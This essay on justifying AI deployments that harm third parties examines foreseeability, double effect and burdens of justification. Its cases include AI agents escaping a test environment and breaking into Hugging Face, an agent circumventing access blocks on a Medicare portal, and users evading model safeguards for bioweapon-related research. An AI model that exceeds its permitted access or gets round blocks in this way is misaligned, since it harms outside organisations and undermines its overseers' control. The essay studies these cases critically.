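# Justifying the deployment of AI systems that foreseeably harm third parties

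## How AI systems harm people who do not use them

Developers release artificial intelligence systems knowing that some people who never chose to use them will be harmed. A user may turn the system on someone else, or the system may do things that nobody asked of it. Moral philosophy and law both bear on what could justify the release and who is entitled to hear that justification. The events of 2026 provide concrete cases for testing the answers.

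These systems run on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts general-purpose models with the narrow ones that dominated commerce until recently. A narrow model learns from data about one domain, so a model that steers a car cannot also diagnose a disease. Developers train a general-purpose model on much of the text on the internet, then improve it with further training, and the same model can then write software, assist with research and answer customers' complaints. It can also run as an agent, a system that forms a plan and carries it out over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Unlike a brake manufacturer, which knows what its product is for, the developer of a frontier model cannot list in advance everything that people will do with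 it or everything it will do for them.

### Forms of deployment

Deployment means putting a system to use, whether through public release, limited access or use within the developer's company. The form of deployment matters to outsiders mostly because it determines who can still withdraw the system when something goes wrong.

- An app or website: the model runs on the developer's computers and members of the public send it requests. The developer can restrict a feature or switch off the whole service.
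- A programming interface: other companies connect their own products to the developer's model. The developer can cut off a customer or retire the model. The customer can withdraw only its own product.
- Access for selected partners: the developer chooses who gets in and can revoke the access later. OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, runs a programme of this sort, to which security teams apply.
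- Open weights: the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set, and anyone can download, run and alter them. After that nobody can withdraw the system, because the developer has no hold over the copies.
- Use inside the company: staff run the model for research, testing or programming. Only the developer can withdraw it, and outsiders often do not know that there is anything to withdraw.

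Open-weight models support open research and let organisations run a model without depending on a supplier. But in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the institute's work on AI and biotechnology, describes tests in which a team found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was "pretty trivial and low-cost", while their capabilities were close to those of frontier models. Hosted models can also be tampered with, as Guerra points out, but the host can respond to an attack it notices.

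Even then, withdrawal only works forwards. Switching off an image generator does nothing about the pictures that people have already saved.

### Users and third parties

A third party is a person affected by an AI system who is not its developer, seller or user. Users accept terms of service, get some benefit from the system and can stop using it. They get hurt too, and families have sued over users' suicides, but the developer has a relationship with users and can warn them and ask for their agreement. Third parties have not agreed to any terms and have no account to close. Many of them find out about the system only after it has affected them.

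A person is a third party in relation to a particular use of an AI system, so someone who chats with a system every day is still a third party to what a stranger does with it. People are now litigating a very similar point in the case of Grok.

### Images of real people made with Grok

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which at the time also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. The account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put its output at more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

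Estimates of how many of these images were sexualised vary by source and method. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand and conservatively estimated that 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, judged about 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 to be sexualised and extrapolated to just over three million. The group counted images of men and children as well as women and treated underwear and swimwear as sexualised, which probably explains much of the gap. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a separate analysis of more than 20,000 images, found people in minimal attire in 53 percent.

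The estimate for children is less certain than the others. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000 over eleven days. With so few cases, sampling error alone could shift the estimate by about a fifth in either direction, which puts the low end at around 19,000. Mistakes in judging a person's age could add further error.

Other tools for making sexual deepfakes already existed. One of the largest forums for them hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Grok differed because it was easy to use, public, and built into a platform where many of the people in the pictures could see them. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" to Grok on 5 January.

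The company responded in stages. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards". According to TechSpot, a spokesperson for X told reporters that people who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and the following week it said that it would stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Those limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website. In early February, Reuters found that Grok was still sexualising pictures of people even when the tester said that the subject had not consented, according to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX*. In October, CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal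 content* reported further restrictions on the separate app for users in Britain. Because xAI hosted the model throughout those nine months, it could have switched the feature off at any time.

More than a dozen people have sued, and in November 2026 Virginia and Oregon became the first states to do so. Some of these cases raise the question of whether a plaintiff is a user or a third party. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who says that Grok produced sexually explicit images of her, sued in New York. xAI then sued her, arguing that X's terms of service require such disputes to be heard in Texas, and in October a federal judge there refused to dismiss the company's suit (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). In September, a judge in California had declined to pause or transfer a proposed class action by other women (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get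 Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). The courts will decide what the contract covers, but morally it seems fairly clear that a woman who opens an account to post has not agreed to let strangers generate sexual images of her.

### Agents that broke into other organisations' systems

Unlike in the Grok case, no person wanted the harm that OpenAI's models caused in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could attack computer systems, and had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them for the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that the company never meant to release. They got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and took solutions to the test.

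Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face, reported that the intrusion ran from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists five customer datasets and some internal credentials among what the models reached. Hugging Face found no sign that its customers had received altered software. OpenAI's review found that the models had also entered four accounts on other services.

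Hugging Face detected the intruder on its own, called the police and published a notice on 16 July without knowing whose system it was. OpenAI came forward five days later. It says its security team had noticed unusual activity internally, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company apparently did not know an outside firm had been hit until it saw the notice. OpenAI has since deactivated the prototype and blocked its own researchers from accessing it.

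The search for similar incidents then uncovered an earlier one. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks and retrieved non-public files. These held aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

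The delay in reporting the breach bothered the government more. Documents tabled in parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the email the next afternoon. The people in charge of the portal did not know about the weakness for almost twelve weeks, so they could not fix it. OpenAI attributed the last month of that period to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

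Anthropic, like OpenAI, has this problem. Its models entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, as Prothom Alo reports in *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

For third parties, a test counts as deployment if the model runs with tools on a network from which it can reach the outside world, because the model is then already in use. People ordinarily distinguish the two, since a careful company tests a system before deploying it. But these agents affected strangers before anyone had decided whether to release them, and the prototype was never going to be released.

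### Help with a biological attack

The gravest harm that people fear from these systems is that a model could give an untrained person enough help to make and release a dangerous pathogen. This has not happened. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started such a project by itself, and Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* calls it "a serious but prospective risk". The evidence about how much help a person could get from a model is mixed.

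*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on hands-on laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. One group had AI models and the other had only the internet. Their overall success rates did not differ significantly. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without models on problems that people can solve at a computer. By contrast, the novices with models in this study were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline.

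Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice. The models' inability to teach hands-on skills is therefore at best part of the explanation for the null result. Because 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, that result is weak reassurance about the systems now in use. This does not mean that an attack is close. Guerra stresses that information is one small step, and that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. Nobody has a good way to test that whole process.

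Some people seem to be trying to use AI to develop bioweapons. Anthropic (2026) listed biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that it had disrupted since December 2025. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips describes five cases in which users evaded controls and disguised the purpose of their research. These users may not have been developing weapons, since research of this kind can have legitimate aims.

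The third parties here include everyone, and no identifiable victim can come forward to complain. Any objection therefore has to come from people who face only a risk of harm, and nobody knows how large that risk is.

### Justification, excuse and liability

When a company has to answer for cases like these, justification, excuse and liability are separate questions. To justify an act is to show that it was right, or at least permissible, given the reasons for and against it. To excuse someone is to grant that the act was wrong but argue that the person does not deserve all or any of the blame. Liability is what a court can make someone pay or suffer. A driver who swerves through a stranger's fence to avoid a child has a justification, while one who crashes through it during a first, unforeseeable seizure has an excuse. Either might have to pay for the fence, depending on local law.

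Much of what the companies have said so far is excuse. "Our models took actions we did not intend", OpenAI said of the Australian breach, in a statement that Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) carried. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Both remarks bear on how much to blame OpenAI. They leave open whether it should have run those models, under those conditions, where a failure of containment would land on other people. (They may not even excuse very much, if the company had good reason to expect this kind of thing.)

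X's warning to people who misuse Grok is similar. Those users deserve blame, but the warning gives no reason for offering them the feature. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* reports that xAI has also sued one user to make him cover the cost of his victims' suits against the company. If xAI wins, the user will have to pay that cost, but the ruling won't settle whether offering the feature was justified.

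OpenAI comes closer to a justification when it explains the July test. It switched off the safeguards to learn the most its models could do, and it argues that defenders need such models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Hugging Face could examine these reasons for the test itself and accept or reject them.

Legal liability is not a reliable guide to whether an act was justified. Under strict liability, which applies whatever care a person took, someone can owe damages for a justified act, and an unjustified act can go unpunished because no statute covers it or nobody can prove the facts. Ramakrishnan expects negligence, which is liability for a lack of reasonable care, to be the main liability doctrine for frontier AI until legislatures act, and defends it as the best one available. But he also warns that fear of lawsuits gives developers a motive not to investigate or disclose their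 systems' risks.

Liability comes after the harm, when there may be nobody able to pay. Anthropic told investors in a November 2026 filing that the harm from a catastrophic incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. Four advocacy groups quote the filing in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a suit against five frontier developers.

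So a deployer must offer more than a promise to pay for harm later. The woman who told Grok that it did not have her permission, Hugging Face, and the Australian government were all objecting to something that had already happened. This raises the question of what a deployer owes in advance to the people who may get hurt. The question applied to xAI before it switched on image editing and to OpenAI before it started its tests, and it will apply to the next developer before it publishes the weights of a model with extensive knowledge of virology.

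## When a harm is foreseeable, and who answers for it

A deployer can owe people reasons in advance only for harm it could have foreseen, so a company benefits from being able to say that nobody could have foreseen what happened. That claim can mean several things. OpenAI presumably did not foresee that its models would spend five days in July breaking into Hugging Face. But it had confined them to a test environment, which suggests that someone had considered that they might get out.

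### Expected victims

One of the more exact definitions comes from Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. He posits that a harm is foreseeable if it is an expected outcome of permitting a type of conduct. His main example, which he takes from the philosopher Rahul Kumar, concerns Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but whose land lies under a busy flight path. Debris falls from an airliner and injures him so badly that he loses his left arm. Ten million people live under flight paths without getting anything out of air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime. Nobody could have predicted that the debris would hit Jeb, but anyone with those figures could have predicted that it would hit somebody. (Endörfer's own interest is in what compensation people like Jeb should get.)

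If ten million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of injury, the expected number of injuries is ten. The chance of at least one injury can be calculated if the injuries are independent, meaning that one person's injury doesn't change the probability of anyone else's. If each of n people has a probability p of injury, each escapes with probability 1 − p, and they all escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For these ten million people, that is about 0.005 percent, so at least one injury is about 99.995 percent likely.

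Endörfer treats two different thresholds as the same. He first says that a harm is expected if each of n people faces a probability of roughly 1/n, and then that it is foreseeable if the probability of at least one victim is near one. If a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk, the expected number of injuries is one, but the chance of at least one injury is only about 63 percent. That chance reaches 95 percent with three expected injuries and 99 percent with between four and five. Jeb's case meets both thresholds. If a company's product has one expected victim, the harm meets the first threshold, but the company could fairly dispute that it meets the second, since there is a better than one in three chance that nobody gets hurt.

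A failure can be far too rare to turn up in ordinary testing and still be close to certain in use, because AI systems run so many times. OpenAI's review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered billions of runs. Nobody outside the company knows how often its agents enter other people's systems, but suppose each run independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of a break-in. At least one break-in would then be about 63 percent likely over a billion runs and more than 99 percent likely over five billion.

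### Harm that comes all at once

In a variant of this case, there is a one-in-a-million chance that a single event injures all ten million people, and otherwise nobody is hurt. Each person's risk and the expected number of injuries are the same as before, but the risks are now perfectly correlated.

| Case | Risk to each person | Expected injuries | Chance of at least one injury |
|---|---|---|---|
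| Ten million people, independent risks | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | about 99.995% |
| One million people, independent risks | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| Ten million people, one shared event | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.0001% |

Defining a foreseeable harm as one that is nearly certain to happen to someone would include the loss of Jeb's arm but exclude the maiming of ten million people. This is less strange for the routine activities Endörfer is writing about, such as flying and driving. He uses the threshold to decide when a future victim's complaint should count at full weight. Below it, he allows that we might discount the complaint because the harm is unlikely, and he notes that philosophers disagree about how. He doesn't say that such risks are unimportant. But anyone who used his definition to decide which harms a developer must answer for would leave out an engineered pandemic, since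 any given release of an AI system will probably not cause one.

AI systems tend to produce correlated risks because every copy of a model has the same parameters and therefore the same flaws, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. If someone finds a way round the safeguards of one copy, it will usually work on the others. A host can correct all of its copies together, but with open weights, people who prefer the flawed version can keep it.

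### What a better definition needs

A better definition has to account for severity as well as likelihood. As Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, American negligence law already does this when a jury decides whether someone took reasonable care. Jurors consider how likely an injury was, how severe it could be and what precautions were available, and the required care increases with either likelihood or severity. Under that approach, a developer can't dismiss a very large harm just because it is unlikely.

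The definition also has to say how much detail the deployer must have foreseen. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because both exposed other people to the same range of dangers. A careful person has to foresee the kind of harm, but not the exact victim or sequence of events.

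Lawyers can exploit this. A plaintiff will describe the kind of harm broadly so that it seems foreseeable, and a defendant will describe it narrowly so that it doesn't. Abungu traces the foreseeability requirement to the idea that people can't guard against a risk they aren't aware of. A reasonable test, then, is whether a careful deployer could have learned from the description what to guard against. "Something may go wrong" is too broad to help, and "The agent will retrieve files from a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June" is far too narrow. "An agent that a website blocks may look for a way round the block" is about right, because an engineer who reads it knows to restrict the agent's network access and watch what it does after a refusal.

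If a harm counts as foreseeable only when the deployer knew of the risk, a company can make harms unforeseeable by not looking for them. Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that developers are best able to foresee harmful AI behaviour but currently have the least incentive to try. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about the fear of lawsuits, and finds it especially worrying because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. The definition of foreseeability should therefore refer to what a deployer would have known after reasonable inquiry. Rane would have courts and regulators start from presumptions against the developer, which the developer could rebut by publishing analyses of the model's behaviour or the results of independent tests.

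So a harm is foreseeable if it is of a known kind and reasonable inquiry would give the deployer good reason either to expect that someone will suffer it or to think it likely enough, given its size, to call for precautions. "Likely enough" is vague, and for the worst harms nobody has a trustworthy probability to replace it. But the definition excludes disasters that someone has only imagined, because good reason requires some evidence of how the system could lead to the harm. The trials with novices and the disguised research that Anthropic caught provide such evidence for a biological attack.

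A deployment that meets the definition can still be acceptable, just as selling cars can be, even though everyone who sells them can foresee road deaths. But the deployer needs to justify the harm, and several of the justifications that companies give are really arguments that someone else, or no one, is responsible for it.

### Harm that nobody intended

OpenAI said that its models took actions it did not intend. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, gives weight to intention. It holds that causing a harm as a side effect of pursuing something good can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. In the standard illustration, one bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while another bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. The two may kill equal numbers, but many people think that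 only the second could be justified.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives four traditional conditions for permissibly causing a foreseen harm. The act must be good or at least neutral in itself. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a proportionately grave reason for allowing it. The entry adds that a plausible version also requires people to minimise the harm they foresee and to look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer, writing about war, argued that people must accept some extra risk or give up some of the benefit to minimise that harm.

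OpenAI's July test meets most of these conditions. Measuring what a model can do is a respectable aim, and the break-in was neither planned nor a means to the measurement. The models took solutions to the test, which if anything spoiled the measurement. But OpenAI must still show that the information was worth the risk to other organisations and that it couldn't have got it more safely, for instance by leaving the models no possible route to the internet. Both questions would need answers even if everyone agreed about OpenAI's intentions. In a similar example from the encyclopedia entry, a physician who intends only to relieve pain still may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine.

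Intention explains part of what is wrong with the Grok images. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends a version of the doctrine of double effect that covers deliberately involving people in any plan that will harm them, whether or not the harm is the aim. He argues that this is harder to justify than causing harm as a side effect, because it presumes that the victim is available for one's purposes. That describes the user who uploads a stranger's photograph, but it is less clear whether it describes xAI. If the company had kept the feature because sexualised pictures drew people to the platform, it too would have been using the women for its purposes. If it only tolerated those pictures for the sake of other uses, they were a side effect.

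Outsiders are badly placed to judge whether a company intended a harm. They lack the evidence, and experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more inclined to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A company's critics will therefore tend to see intention where its admirers see an accident. It is usually more productive to ask what the deployer knew and what else it could have done.

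### Doing harm and enabling it

A deployer may also say that someone else did the harm. Most people think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* summarises Foot's account, which separates the two by how a person is related to the sequence of events that ends in the harm. A person does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going, and only allows harm by failing to stop it or by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it. Foot called removing the obstacle "enabling".

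Others have doubted that enabling harm should be classed with allowing it. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland compare cases in which a cart rolls downhill and injures Tom. If John pushed the cart, he did the harm. If the cart was already rolling and John failed to put a rock in its way, he allowed it. But suppose a rock already lay in the cart's path and John removed it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is doing or allowing, and Barry and colleagues think it is neither. John acted rather than merely failing to act, but no complete causal process runs from his action to the injury, because the cart was already moving.

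When asked how much the person involved should have to do for the victim afterwards, respondents treated enabling harm more like doing it when the enabler was at fault, and more like allowing it when the enabler was innocent. This is evidence about what people think, which may not be what is right, but the pattern is sensible. So calling a developer an enabler doesn't tell us much about what it owes the victim until we know whether it was at fault, which depends partly on what it could foresee.

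A model that helps someone make a pathogen seems to remove a barrier, as in the rock example. People are protected from such attacks partly because few would-be attackers know how to carry them out, and a model that teaches them weakens that protection. Fiona Woollard, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, holds that removing a barrier can count as doing harm if the barrier belongs to the victim. Other people's ignorance of virology doesn't belong to anyone in particular, so on her account the developer probably still counts as allowing the harm. That seems too lenient if the developer knows what the barrier protects against.

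A developer can cause a harm even if its actions only made the harm more probable. A poisoner whose dose has a 20 percent chance of failing still kills the victim if the dose works.

### Knives, cars and a locksmith

A company can still be responsible for a harm that a user freely chose to cause, just as a getaway driver is no less guilty because the robber is guiltier. X's warning to Grok's users suggests the opposite argument, that because the user freely chose to do wrong, the user is responsible and the company is not. This argument wrongly assumes that responsibility is a fixed amount, so that whatever the user bears reduces the company's share.

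Courts have long been willing to hold a person liable even when someone else's act came between that person's conduct and the harm. In *Scott v. Shepherd* (1773), a man threw a lighted firework into a crowded market, two stallholders in turn threw it on, and it put out someone's eye. The court held the first thrower liable. Abungu finds an early suggestion in Justice Blackstone's dissent that such acts need not break the chain of causation if the injury was a predictable result. But the stallholders were protecting themselves and their goods, so the case is less useful for judging situations where the intervening person chooses to do harm.

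Recent writers on AI liability mostly want to divide responsibility. *Acting with AI* (2026) rejects the idea that either the human who gave the instruction or the company bears all of it. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes a proposal by Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar, to examine five layers of human choice: the objective, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions and the care taken afterwards. At each layer, a court would ask whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm and how to divide the responsibility. A user who deliberately bypasses reasonable safeguards bears some responsibility, and a company that ignored a known weakness may too.

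Defenders of AI companies most like to compare AI systems to kitchen knives, whose makers are not held responsible for stabbings. In *Virtual Intelligence and the Accountability Chain*, the newsletter writer chorrocks replies that knives, unlike companion apps, don't study their users or try to keep their attention. That may be a good reply when an app hurts its own user, but it has little bearing on a model that helps one person attack another.

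For third parties, the more important differences are practical. A knife adds little to what an attacker could do with other things in the kitchen, and nobody knows how to make one that cuts meat but not people. The maker can foresee stabbings but can do almost nothing to prevent them except stop selling knives, which would be a great loss to cooks. If someone found a cheap change to the handle that prevented half of all stabbings, manufacturers who refused to adopt it would need to justify their refusal, even if the attackers acted freely.

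With cars the harm is larger and much of it comes from drivers' choices, yet manufacturers still have to plan for crashes and answer for bad brakes. Governments also require driving tests, number plates and insurance before people can drive on the road. (Mill similarly proposed that sellers of poisons record who bought them.) Developers who compare their models to cars are comparing them to a product whose makers and drivers must meet all these requirements.

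The case of a locksmith shows why it matters what someone knows about a harm and how easily she could prevent it. Suppose she teaches an evening class in opening locks. Most of her students want a trade or a hobby, but she knows from experience to expect that two or three in every thousand will turn to burglary. She enables those burglaries and can foresee them, yet it still seems acceptable for her to teach, especially if she takes names and saves the most dangerous techniques for people in the trade. Then the police tell her that members of this year's class are breaking into houses with a method she taught them last week, and she carries on teaching it. Her students choose as freely as they did before, but she now knows about these burglaries and could easily prevent others.

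By early January xAI was in a similar position. It knew what people were doing with Grok and could switch the feature off. Its position was worse in one way, because Grok itself made the pictures on the company's computers. That is closer to taking part in the harm than to supplying a tool for it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights takes no part in any particular misuse, so it has no chance to refuse one and must foresee harms before publication. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that would hold developers of open-weight models strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from later uses and modified versions, for five years after release. The five-year limit is presumably a compromise, since copies of the weights will still work after it ends.

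The user's free choice matters to some extent. If people had to answer for everything that others did with their help, nobody could safely teach chemistry or sell rope. We are entitled to assume that others will obey the law until we have good evidence that some of them won't. Once we have that evidence, how much a deployer has to answer for depends on how much its system adds to what wrongdoers could do anyway and on the burden of stopping them, including what everyone else would lose if the system were held back.

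### Agents and the people they act for

When an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody asked it to attack, no user is to blame. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, assumes that such systems are not yet responsible for what they do, and treats them as proxies that make decisions on behalf of humans. It is often unclear whether those humans are "low-level" agents, such as the individual user or the kind of worker the machine replaces, or "high-level" agents, such as designers and regulators, who can control the behaviour of many machines at once. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem, and shows that the answer affects how the machine should treat risk.

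Thoma gives the example of a rescue centre that can send a team to either of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, and has an even chance of saving three people or nobody at the second. The second option saves more people on average, 1.5 rather than one, but many people facing the choice once would take the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. A designer, however, makes the choice for every centre that uses the software. Over a hundred such choices, the cautious policy saves exactly 100 people, while the riskier one saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma argues that caution therefore looks unreasonable when the designer is choosing a policy for so many cases.

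If designers take the user's point of view, more people will almost certainly die overall than if they take the high-level view. But under the high-level view, users have to live with decisions they would not have made, and companies or governments gain control over matters that individuals used to decide. Thoma thinks this casts doubt on the popular idea that designers and users share responsibility, because it seems unfair to blame a user for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of cases.

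A user who asks an agent to look up public spending on medicine has little reason to expect it to commit a break-in, but for the company that runs the agent billions of times, a break-in may be close to certain. Only the company can foresee this failure and change how the agent behaves everywhere. That is a good reason to put most of the burden of justification on the company, at least where the user has done nothing unusual.

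Thoma's argument for accepting risk at the high level holds only if, as she states, the hundred rescues are independent. If every centre runs the same model, and the model is either right or wrong about accidents of this type, the rescues succeed or fail together. The riskier policy then has a 50 percent chance of saving 300 people and a 50 percent chance of saving nobody. Repetition no longer evens out the results, so a designer has as much reason for caution as a person who faces the choice once. Since copies of a model share their flaws, developers can't assume that good and bad outcomes will average out across a deployment.

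Some legal scholars conclude that the usual rules of negligence don't work for AI agents, because no reasonable person could foresee what the system's own makers could not. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disagrees, arguing that AI decisions, like human ones, are imperfect, so wider use will inevitably bring some harm. An employer can't say which of its thousand drivers will crash this year, but it would be foolish to tell a court that a crash was unforeseeable.

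Abungu goes further and argues that developers created this unpredictability themselves. They chose large neural networks over simpler, more transparent methods because the networks perform better, and they gave agents goals instead of specifying every step. He concludes that courts should treat it as foreseeable that agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). He would leave juries to decide whether the developer took enough care and whether the injury was too remote. He is writing about physical injury, but his reasoning applies equally to a break-in.

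Abungu considers three objections: that unpredictability comes with the technology whatever anyone chooses, that companies spend a great deal on making their models easier to interpret, and that the whole industry builds models this way. He answers the last well, since courts have often found an entire industry careless. His reply about research spending, that it repairs a problem the developers created, is also fair. He is less convincing about the technology, because the transparent alternatives he lists, such as decision trees and shallow networks, can't do what frontier models do. A frontier developer limited to them couldn't build its product at all.

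But his conclusion doesn't depend on that point. Even if nobody could build a predictable frontier model, developers would know that theirs were unpredictable and would still choose where to run them and what to connect them to, including whether to give them internet access. Since the summer of 2026, developers have also known what kind of failure to expect, because agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have entered other people's systems.

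## Who must justify: the one who imposes the risk or the one who objects

A developer that can foresee a harm may still think that anyone who objects to a release should say what is wrong with it. The people at risk may think the developer should explain itself first. This dispute usually involves three burdens, which can fall on different parties, though both sides tend to call it a dispute about the burden of proof.

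### Reasons, evidence and losses

The burden of justification is the duty to give reasons that the affected people should accept. The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence, and whoever has it loses the argument if the evidence is not found. The third burden is the loss that someone bears when nobody can tell whether an activity is too dangerous. If the activity goes ahead, other people bear whatever harm follows, and if it stops, the person who wanted to do it loses the benefit.

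Suppose a man keeps a large tank of solvent in his garden, and the woman next door is afraid it will catch fire. He is putting her in danger, so he should tell her why he needs it there. But he may know very little about solvents, and the fire service can inspect the tank, so it makes sense for them to supply the evidence. If the inspector can't tell whether the tank is safe, someone still has to decide whether to leave it there over the weekend, with the neighbour bearing the risk, or to move it and have the man pay for storage.

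The burdens of explanation and risk were badly divided in the Medicare breach. OpenAI had run the agent and owed the Australian government an explanation, and only OpenAI had the records that showed what the agent had done. But the people in charge of the portal bore a risk they knew nothing about until OpenAI told them.

In the courts, a loss stays with the victim unless the victim can shift it to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* describes tort law, the law of wrongs for which people can claim damages, as one institution that lets victims do this. Insurance is another. Since the victim normally has to prove the case, uncertainty about what caused an injury usually leaves the victim with the loss.

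The developer has the best access to the facts, which favors giving it the burden of proof, but it also wants a particular answer. Even honest experts make mistakes, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for a layperson, the possibility of expert error may be a dominant part of the risk of a complex technology. A reassuring test report therefore doesn't complete a developer's justification, because the people at risk can reasonably ask what happens to them if the report is wrong. Deciding who must justify the risk also doesn't settle how much safety a developer should have to prove when the evidence is poor, which is a question about precaution.

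### The argument that the deployer must justify

The case for placing the burden of justification on the deployer has three premises:

1. People have a claim against others not to expose them to serious risk.
2. Deploying a frontier model exposes third parties to such risk.
3. Anyone who overrides a claim owes reasons to the person who holds it.

If all three are true, the deployer owes reasons to third parties. This fairly modest conclusion leaves open whether the reasons are good enough, who has to supply the evidence and who pays for any harm. Believers in a presumption of liberty would still reject it, because they think people may act as they choose until someone shows sufficient reason to stop them.

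The second premise is true of only some deployments. It was true of Grok's image editing, and of OpenAI's tests once the models had a route to the internet. For biological attacks, it depends on how much help a model gives, and the evidence on that is mixed. It is probably false of a small model that transcribes meetings on someone's laptop, so the argument doesn't cover everything people call AI.

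Someone who judges acts only by their total expected benefits and harms would reject the third premise. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* explains that this approach makes no moral distinction between exposing yourself to a danger for some advantage and exposing someone else to the same danger. On this view, a large enough gain to one person can always make up for another's loss. A company that reasons this way may have shown that its release does more good than harm, but it hasn't told the people who will be harmed why the harm should fall on them.

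### A right against risk

In the standard example for the first premise, someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out. Nobody is harmed, so a right not to be harmed can't explain why the act is wrong. Yet a bystander would be justified in using force to prevent it, and the state would be justified in punishing it. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, infers that we have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. He calls this claim the Risk Thesis.

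McCarthy relies on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's account of rights, in which rights are not absolute. Suppose you are away on holiday and I suddenly need a little of your medicine to save my life. I may take it, but I then owe you compensation, which I wouldn't owe if the medicine weren't yours. So you kept your right even though I was permitted to infringe it. Whether an infringement is permissible depends on how far the good it does outweighs the burden on the right's holder. I may not take the medicine for fun, or if you need it to stay alive.

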